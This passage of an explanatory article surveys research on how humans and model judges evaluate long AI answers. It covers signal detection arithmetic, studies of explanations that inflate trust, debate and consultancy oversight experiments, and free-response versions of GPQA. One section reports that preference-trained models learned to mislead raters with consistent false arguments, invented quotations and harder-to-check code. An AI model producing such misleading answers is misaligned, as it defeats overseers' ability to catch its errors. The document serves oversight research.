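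Long answers also strain memory. In *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of people looking for errors in a model's reasoning, several participants could not trace the conclusion back to its premises when the text corrected itself, branched or revised something earlier. Some participants judged the initial plan, others looked for key assumptions, and one watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. These findings come from interviews and don't include a count of missed errors. Two people taking a multiple-choice test have at least read the same four options, but the interviews suggest that two raters who reach the same verdict on a long answer may have checked different parts of it.

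Tidier formatting does not necessarily help raters judge a long explanation. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often reported errors in correct solutions, and they had high trust in the solutions but little willingness to check them. A clear layout can apparently make readers feel that they understand a solution without helping them judge it.

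### One verdict from many steps

Once the rater has judged the steps, they have to combine the results. Suppose a solution has n steps and the rater accepts it only if every step passes. If a right step passes with probability h and a wrong one with probability f, and the verdicts are independent, the rater accepts

hⁿ of the solutions that are right throughout, and

f × hⁿ⁻¹ of the solutions with one wrong step.

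The solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps. A rater who objects to 5% of correct steps would accept 63% of correct nine-step solutions. To accept 90% of them, the rater could object to no more than about 1.2% of correct steps, which requires a very lenient threshold at each step.

That leniency lets errors through. If a rater with a d′ of 1.32, which corresponds to the GPQA experts' multiple-choice score, judged whole answers and accepted 90% of the right ones, they would accept 48% of the wrong ones. If the rater instead judged nine steps with the same sensitivity to each, and still accepted 90% of right solutions, they would accept 75% of solutions with one wrong step. The rater would need a d′ of about 2.2 for each step to bring this down to 48%.

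It may well be that high for some steps, since a slip in arithmetic is much easier to judge than a page of argument. Many flawed solutions also contain several wrong steps, which gives the rater more than one chance to find an error. The calculation applies best to a long, mostly sound answer with one subtle mistake, which is what a capable model is likely to produce. Small doubts don't accumulate in this way for a test-taker comparing four options.

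### Longer explanations and confidence

Many raters will not check every step, and may go by their overall impression instead. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how an explanation's length affects that impression in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across several experiments, 301 people read language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some answers came with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with short ones (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of the model's confidence.

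Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations. To see whether they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference.

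Participants scored slightly better, about 0.59 to 0.60, with explanations that the models wrote without instructions about length or tone. That is close to the 59% that signal detection theory predicts for GPQA's non-experts when they compare a right answer with a wrong one, although the people and questions were different. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that the explanations did not convey.

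### Explanations of right and wrong answers

An explanation can make people more accurate overall and still make them worse at catching errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Participants judged 59% of the claims correctly without help and 74% with a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT. On claims ChatGPT got right, accuracy was 87% with its help and 61% without. On claims it got wrong, accuracy was 35% with its help and 49% without.

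ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. A third group, which read Wikipedia passages instead, reached almost the same overall accuracy (73%) and correctly judged 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. However, they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a situation closer to that of a GPQA rater. High school graduates each judged eight answers from a language model to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very selective Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct verdict. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning (the text it produced on the way to the answer),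 a summary of that reasoning, an explanation in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people.

The table shows how often participants in the two experiments accepted right and wrong answers, with d′ and c calculated from those rates. The unaided group in Si and colleagues' experiment saw no verdict from ChatGPT, so for that group the table shows how often their own verdicts matched ChatGPT's.

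| Experiment and material shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Si and colleagues: verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Palod and colleagues: explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Palod and colleagues: full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
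| Palod and colleagues: summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues describe explanations and reasoning traces as persuasive without being informative, but their figures support only the first part of that claim. The threshold for accepting an answer fell when people saw the full reasoning or an explanation in favour of the answer, but sensitivity was higher in every group that saw an explanation of any kind. Readers of the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw bare answers, and no more wrong ones. However, with about 100 verdicts on wrong answers per group, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points. None of the differences in sensitivity can be distinguished from chance, and neither can the rise from 54% to 58% in wrong answers accepted.

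Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the model's full reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and were right 67% of the time. A developer who selects explanations by asking raters whether they were useful could therefore end up with ones that produce worse verdicts.

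### Machine judges

Experiments can collect far more verdicts from language models than from people. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that process both text and images. Each model saw a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer without a reference answer. The researchers changed only the explanations that accompanied the answers.

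On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Rejections of right answers also fell, from 23.3% to about 12%. The threshold moved towards acceptance by about 0.4, while the average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, because the judges accepted more right answers, which made up for most of their extra mistakes on wrong ones.

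The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Generic text that looked like an explanation but contained no specific argument made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. The researchers also tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, which on average worked no better than a plain justification. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

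The effect on ratings was larger when the answer and explanation formed one continuous text, as they usually do in a free-form answer. But not every model showed the effect. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

Some of these results may not carry over to people. The judges were models that had the evidence in a picture, and models of this kind tend to rely too heavily on text. A person looking at the same chart might trust what they saw. A rater with a hard chemistry question has nothing comparable to look at and could be easier to sway. People also skim, get tired and lose track, so an empty but professional-looking explanation might impress them even though it had no such effect on the models. In the human experiments, explanations in favour of an answer also lowered the threshold for accepting it, but sensitivity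 seemed to rise too.

Smooth writing may contribute to the effect. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) inserted true but irrelevant facts into coherent reasoning. This made nearly all of their machine judges more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false facts instead increased rejections further. The judges' decisions therefore depended on both the accuracy of the reasoning and how well it flowed.

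### When an explanation exposes an error

Explanations can also help a rater who could never have found the answer. Suppose the model had written in its answer to the enzyme question that the enzyme is dilute enough to ignore the inhibitor bound to it. A non-expert could compare 40 nM of enzyme with 8 nM of inhibitor and see that this is false. A bare answer of 8 nM would not include this claim to check. The rater might therefore score no better than chance on the multiple-choice version and still reject the written answer for the right reason.

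The entrance exam experiment offers some evidence for this. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 47% of bare answers correctly, compared with 59% when they also saw the model's full reasoning. GPQA's non-experts would be in that position on most questions. When participants said they knew the answer, they judged 80% of bare answers correctly but only 64% with the reasoning, though few verdicts fell into this category. The reasoning may have helped more when participants didn't know the answer because they had little else to base a judgement on.

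In one test by Tu and colleagues, a small model answered 500 factual questions and got only 23% right. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong judge, assessed these answers, seeing the small model's reasoning raised its share of correct verdicts from 76% to 84%. It accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, but rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. These rates imply that its d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, while its threshold moved from lenient to strict. Its accuracy still rose because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected more of them. A weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, became more lenient after reading the reasoning, accepting 86% of the wrong answers, up from 50%.

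Pandit and colleagues find another comparison encouraging. When three models checked their own olympiad solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly. This shows only that the models did better than they would have by accepting every step, which would have made the two shares equal.

Some features of an explanation help people find errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the explanation came with sources or was inconsistent. Expressions of doubt can also help. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared mainly on low-confidence answers, participants' estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Bare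 multiple-choice options contain none of these signals, so a test score can't show how well a rater uses them.

Committing to an answer before reading an explanation may also help raters resist the explanation if it is wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People whose first judgement was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, but people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct verdict only 34% of the time. Committing first seems to have made people reluctant to switch without making them very good at telling when the AI was right. It would protect few GPQA non-experts from wrong explanations, because they start with a right answer on only about a third of the questions, even when they can see the options.

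### Answers trained to win approval

Preference training could remove the signals that help raters find errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after training on rewards meant to imitate human approval. In the reading task, 35 people with experience of this kind of work saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

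The false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65% on the reading questions and from 30% to 48% on the programs. A second version of the reading experiment, with a more general reward, produced a similar rise, from 47% to 70%. Raters spent as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones.

Raters made a true accept-or-reject judgement only in the programming task. In the reading task, the right answer was always on the screen, so accepting a wrong answer meant choosing it over the right one. Random guessing would have produced that mistake half the time. After training, raters who saw an argument for the wrong answer made it more often than that.

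Training changed the models' writing in ways that made errors harder to see. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which raters easily noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations more believable. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed all the tests raters wrote, whereas earlier ones had usually failed the first.

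The training had serious faults, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model in the reading task never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw passages cut so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. It had little to learn except how to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign that it was gaming the reward disappeared.

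Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They criticise how the misleading answers were produced. The false acceptance rates still measure how people responded to those answers, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training produces such answers.

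## What oversight experiments with raters measured

Scalable oversight researchers have tested whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Participants in these experiments read what a model has written and decide whether to believe it, which is closer to a rater's task than taking an exam is. But most of the experiments still list the possible answers, so their results may not hold for raters who see one free-form answer.

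Many of the experiments use consultancy or debate. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two models argue in front of the judge, usually for opposing answers. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. In the usual form of consultancy, the experimenters assign the model the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for. A judge who always agrees with the model scores 50% in the usual form and matches the model's accuracy in open consultancy. A score of 70% is therefore better than blind agreement in the usual form, but worse than blind agreement in open consultancy if the model is right 75% of the time.

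### Questioning a model about four options

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks that a model can do better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model and without help from experts, who later judge how well they did. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with a language model and then picked one of four options. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories and had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

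| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |

On average, participants working with the model did better than the model alone or participants without it. The averages cover only eight people, because the researchers dropped the best performer from each of the two groups of five. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, higher than any score the model got.

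Participants in this experiment chose from several options and never had to accept or reject a single answer. On the exam questions, they found it helpful to ask the model whether each option was true or false, starting a new conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. A rater with one free-form answer would have to think up the alternatives first. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real supervisor. Bowman and colleagues list this feedback and the use of unambiguous multiple-choice questions among their limitations.

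Participants may have benefited from the model without being good at judging its arguments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations about exam questions. Participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and a second dataset showed a larger difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

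The correction for guessing allows a rough check of this idea. A score of 57% on four-option questions implies that participants knew 43% of the answers. If they gave those answers and accepted the model's answers on the remaining 57% of questions, and the model was right on 57% of those, they would score about 76%, close to their actual 75%. The match doesn't prove that they followed this rule, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard. Hard questions would also lead to longer conversations whatever strategy participants used. But the rule would produce the whole gain even if no participant could tell a good argument from a bad one.

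The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, and participants scored 77%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Participants could check the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the story.

### Checking written answers with web research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5 and could not use the web. The model had been asked the same questions directly beforehand, and had answered three of each person's four correctly and one incorrectly. Participants scored 55% before the conversations and 71% after them, less than the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's original answers. They were right in 72 of the 192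 cases (38%) where the original answer was wrong, and in about 82% of the cases where it was right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies.

The second experiment is the closest to non-experts with web access judging a model's written answers. It involved 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done a small version of the task well. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that a search for the text would not bring up the original. Each question had three stages:

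1. Participants read the question and both options, and set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was.
2. They read a step-by-step answer from GPT-4 and moved the slider again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was in fact right on 36 of the 48 questions.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and set the slider a final time.

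Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 about what to check in its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. Participants in a second wave earned $15 for each correct answer on top of their basic pay, but scored about the same. The suggested questions may have been poor. For the 12 test questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

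The overall score doesn't show how many of GPT-4's errors participants caught. A participant who accepted 97% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones would score 74% on this set, and so would one who accepted 82% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

Another ten people answered the same questions using web searches but without seeing GPT-4's answers, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and the 95% confidence interval for the group's average runs from about 64% to 82%.

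If 73% is about right, though, the participants in the main experiment should have been able to improve on GPT-4's answers. Under signal detection theory, a rater whose own research scores 73%, whose errors are unrelated to the model's, and who gives each source the right weight would score about 80% and catch nearly 40% of the model's errors. Participants scored only 74%. They may have made errors on the same questions as GPT-4, or they may have trusted the written answers too much.

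The participants in the second experiment were also far better than GPQA's non-experts at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score of 73% with two options corresponds to a d′ of about 0.87, compared with 0.32 for the non-experts' 34% with four options. Raters with a d′ of 0.87 and a neutral threshold would judge about 67% of single answers correctly. The participants could therefore often find the answer themselves, but they still did no better than the model.

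### Confidence after research

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A rater may gain confidence whenever a search supports any claim in the answer, even if the error is elsewhere. For example, someone judging the invented enzyme answer could become more confident in it after finding the Cheng–Prusoff relation online.

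However, even an unbiased rater would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. If most wrong answers contain a claim that a search can refute, 20 minutes of searching without finding one is evidence that the answer is right. Participants also learned something from the process, since between the first slider setting and the last, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. To separate bias from reasonable inference, researchers could ask a randomly chosen group to research each question before reading the model's answer.

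Average confidence in the right answer is a poor measure of what the research achieved. It would have risen even if participants had become more confident in every GPT-4 answer by the same amount, because most of those answers were right.

### How the options shaped the written answers

GPT-4's answers were several paragraphs long, like free-form answers, but they discussed the listed options. The researchers had shown the model both options and told it that exactly one was correct. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two translations differ in one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. GPT-4's answer points this out and explains that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". A participant could check this by looking up two words. A rater who saw only one translation would have to check every word and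 the grammar, without knowing where an error was likely to be.

The enzyme question would also become easier in this format, because a written answer comparing 8 nM with 28 nM would draw attention to the 20 nM difference, which is half the enzyme's concentration.

A rater who rejects one of two options knows which answer to give instead, and evidence for the second option counts as evidence against the first. In the Lojban question, a rater who confirmed that *klaku* was the right word could reject *krixa* without finding anything wrong with it. To reject a single free-form answer, a rater has to find a flaw in it or solve the problem independently and get a different result.

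### Choosing between two statements after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. Participants saw two statements about a scientific or technical subject, one true and one false, and chose the one they believed. In the main debate experiment, 92 people then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned one copy, which defended the statement the researchers assigned to it. Everyone then chose again.

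| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. It corrected about as many people as debate did but misled five times as many, as we would expect if people tended to follow a persuasive model whichever side it argued.

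The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates its effect. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may be a return to a more typical level. At the end, 53 of the 92 members were right, and a group guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. But two other groups read similar debates and gave their verdicts before discussing them with other people or with models. Across all three groups, which had 324 members, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Debate therefore seems to have helped by about ten points, although people still chose the false statement about four times out of ten.

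One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research, then shifted its priorities after concluding that supersonic travel was not viable. The false statement is partly accurate because the US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971. Participants could choose the ban as the better of the two, but a rater who saw only the statement about research, with an argument for it, could reasonably accept much of it. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them.

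A debate between a true and a false statement also guarantees that one side argues for the truth. If a developer instead asked two models for free-form answers, both could be wrong, in the same way or in different ways. The judge might then pick the better-argued wrong answer, and the debate would look successful.

### Accepting or rejecting one claim or solution

Human participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made something closer to an accept-or-reject judgement. They read a debate or a consultancy, then decided whether single claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The researchers balanced true and false claims across participants, so nobody could do well by believing every claim. But a claim is much shorter than a written answer to an expert question. Participants also had to rely on the models' arguments without access to the scientific sources, whereas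 GPQA's non-experts could search the web.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested accept-or-reject judgements of complete solutions, but with language models as judges. A stronger model wrote a program for a competition problem or filled in the answer grid of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a test of abstract reasoning. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, given the problem and the solution. In consultancy, the first model also defended its solution. In debate, a critic joined in and stated whether it agreed. Neither the first model nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment. Software tests or a hidden answer grid determined whether each solution was correct.

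Elasky and colleagues report a measure called macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because the share of right solutions varied between tasks and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Each has the form

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For wrong solutions, precision is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. For right solutions, the definitions are the same with acceptance in place of rejection.

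Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate, with an F1 of 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who accepts 70% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 therefore penalises a judge who approves everything. However, if 90 of the 100 were right, the second judge's macro-F1 would fall to 0.56, even with the same percentages of right and wrong solutions accepted.

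Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In those three, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct solutions that judges rejected stayed about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This suggests that one independent critique could help a judge who sees a single answer, with little extra computation.

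In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, included an independent check in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one. A human rater could make the same mistake by summarising a critic's objections instead of testing them.

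The judges' ability to solve the problems did not predict which of them would benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles unaided and benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not. Five pairings on two kinds of task are too few to establish a general rule, but the result bears directly on the use of non-experts' scores as a measure of how well they judge.

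Elasky and colleagues also report that every stronger model judged solutions better than it produced them. The models solved 60–74% of the problems and judged 76–91% of the solutions correctly. Guessing could account for most of this difference. A model that can solve 60% of the problems and tosses a coin on the rest would judge 80% of the solutions correctly, and one that can solve 74% would reach 87%.

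The results may not carry over to people or to other subjects. A judge can work through a program with a sample input or compare a puzzle grid with the examples. Similarly, the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run tests. Answers about surgery or contract law usually can't be checked in a comparable way. Elasky and colleagues hope critics would also help with tasks such as judging research proposals, but they did not test this.

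### What each format guarantees

None of these studies combined human raters, expert questions and free-form answers without listed alternatives.

| Study | Decision | What the format guarantees | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People pick one of four options after questioning a model | One option is right | Whether they would accept a wrong answer shown alone |
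| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | People pick one of two options after reading an answer and searching the web | One option is right | Whether they could find the error without a second option |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | People pick one of two statements | One statement is true and a model defends it | How they judge when no model defends the truth |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People call a single claim true or false | The claim is either true or false | How they judge a long answer to an expert question |
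| Elasky and colleagues | Models accept or reject one solution | A test can settle whether the solution is right | How people would do, especially where no such test exists |

Removing the options from the questions in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment would bring it much closer to a rater's task. GPT-4 would answer without seeing any alternatives, and participants would accept or reject what it wrote. The experiment would also need enough wrong answers to estimate each participant's false acceptance rate. Participants in the original experiment each saw 12, so the estimate for one person could have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A model as accurate as GPT-6 Astra is on GPQA Diamond would produce only about two wrong answers in 48. Experimenters could add more, but raters who noticed that errors were common might reject more answers than they would in ordinary work.

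## Free-response versions of expert questions and how they are scored

Without the options, an expert question can be used to show raters one free-form answer at a time. AI researchers have already converted several question sets in this way, mainly to find out how often models can answer without a list to choose from. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Remove the options and keep the right one as the reference answer.
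2. Check that the question is specific enough to answer without options and has only one right answer.
3. Rewrite the questions that fail this check, or drop them.
4. Collect free-form answers and check whether each says the same as the reference answer. Researchers call this answer matching.

### Which questions can lose their options

The invented enzyme question passes the check. It gives every value needed and asks for a total concentration, and the only right answer is 28 nM (or the equivalent 0.028 µM). The sample GPQA question about telling two quantum states apart fails, because without the answer choices any sufficiently large energy difference is right. A rewrite could ask for the smallest sufficient difference, but it would have to define "sufficient", because physicists use more than one convention for the width of an energy level.

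Chandak and colleagues put all of GPQA Diamond through this process. Four language models answered the 198 questions without options, and two of the researchers independently graded the 792 answers. They accepted a number if it was within 1% of the reference answer, and a worded answer only if it included everything in the reference answer. They also rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough and whether its answer was unique, and discussed the questions they disagreed on. The free-form set kept only the 126 questions (64%) that both graders rated highly on both points.

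The researchers dropped the questions that failed instead of rewriting them, which changes what a set covers. In MMLU-Pro, where the same team kept 493 questions, the share from law, psychology and history fell sharply because questions with numerical answers are more likely to make sense without answer options. A converted set therefore has a larger share of calculations, which may be easier for a rater to check than a legal argument.

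### Scores without options

On the 126 Diamond questions, models scored more than 20 points lower without answer options than with them, and the best reached about 60%. Unclear questions can't explain much of that drop, since the graders had removed them. The models' ranking also changed. Llama 4 Scout fell, for example, while some small OpenAI models rose.

Newer models do better. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the options from Diamond questions and had five language models vote on whether each answer matched the reference. The eleven models that answered both versions averaged 66% with options and 51% without, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

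Chen describes no step for dropping questions that can't be answered without their options, so part of this gap may come from reasonable answers that didn't match the reference answer. In the free-form test, only 79 of 130 questions had usable answers from all 18 models, and the panel marked every model wrong on 10 of those 79. That count falls to 3 if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 19 if all the judges must approve. No person checked the panel's verdicts, and an expert would have to read those 10 questions to find out whether they are hard or just ambiguous.

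The gap varies across other expert question sets. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge with 480 six-option questions from many occupations, and *ROUNDS* (2026) tests seven models on medical diagnosis.

| Question set | Models | With options | Without options | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Chen) | Average of 11 | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| GPQA Diamond (Chen) | Best score | 91% | 77% | 14 |
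| Occupational knowledge (*ORQA*) | Three leading models | 78–80% | 71–73% | 7–9 |
| Medical questions (*ROUNDS*) | Average of 7 | 77% | 57% | 20 |
| Public skin disease set (*ROUNDS*) | Average of 7 | 80% | 44% | 35 |

Twelve models in *From Small to Large* (2026) scored an average of 31 points lower on 2,576 medical questions when the answer options were removed. On individual cases, however, a model can do better without options. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six patient cases in both formats, with the same images and clinical questions. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 changed with the format, and in 10 of those 16 the model passed only without options. On one case about a worn cervical spine, one model passed with options and all seven passed without them.

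As with the medical students who typed very short answers, subtracting a fixed amount would not convert one kind of score into the other. But the lower scores are useful for testing raters, because a model that gets 77% right makes about 11 mistakes in 48 questions instead of two.

### Grading with the reference answer in hand

The people who graded the 792 free-form answers to GPQA questions had the reference answer in front of them, so their grading doesn't show how well raters judge such answers without one. They spent about five minutes on each question and its four answers, while GPQA's non-experts spent more than half an hour per question and got most of them wrong. Chandak and colleagues say that a person can grade such specialised answers only by comparing them with the reference. On the enzyme question, for example, a grader who knows nothing about enzymes can reject an answer by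 seeing that "8 nM" and "28 nM" differ.

The same researchers measured how much the reference answer helps language models judge answers. On the MATH competition problems, the large model DeepSeek-V3 reached a Scott's π (agreement beyond chance) of 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with less than a hundredth as many parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, so having the answer made up for much of its lack of ability.

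Judges without a reference also did worse on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. In more than 80% of their errors, the frontier judges, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, accepted answers that the human graders had marked wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same tendency in smaller models, where false acceptances made up 60–65% of the three best judges' errors.

These percentages are shares of errors, not false acceptance rates. If half of the answers are right, a judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones makes four false acceptances for every right answer rejected, so 80% of the errors are false acceptances. The share is the same for a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It also depends on how many answers are wrong. A judge with a neutral threshold, who errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers, would reach 80% if 80% of the answers were wrong. The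 best models got about 60% right, which suggests that the judges were also lenient, but confirming this would require the rates at which they accepted right and wrong answers.

### What matching leaves out

Answer matching checks only the final answer. Suppose a model correctly calculates 8 nM for the enzyme question, then adds 20 nM "to allow for impurities in the inhibitor". The total matches the reference answer, although the model has missed the point of the question. A rater who reads the explanation has good reason to object. The objection matters if the answer becomes training data, because the model learns from the explanation as well as the number.

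Many answers are also neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes instead of the usual two. These include answers that leave out part of what the question asked for, answers that add true details, and answers that contain the right answer along with something false. If a question asks for three European cities, an answer that names two is incomplete, and one that names three and adds Cairo mixes the right answer with a false one. A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference would accept the Cairo answer, but a careful rater might not.

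Experts who use language models to answer questions about research papers often get answers that are only partly right. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) reports that experts described answers with the right general idea but wrong values or terms, and extra background that hid the main error and made checking harder. An experiment that labels every answer right or wrong has to put these answers in one of the two groups or leave them out.

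The reference answer may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models increasingly agree on an answer other than the official one, and found 6 among 165 GPQA Diamond questions. The official answers to these questions could be wrong, or the distractors could be fooling capable models, as GPQA's writers intended. If an official answer is wrong, scoring by match to it penalises models that answer correctly, and a rater who accepts their answers appears to be mistaken.

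Some questions have no single reference answer. Chandak and colleagues exclude translations, proofs, programs and questions with several different right answers from their method. Their results don't apply to these tasks, which make up much of what raters judge.

### Judging statements one at a time

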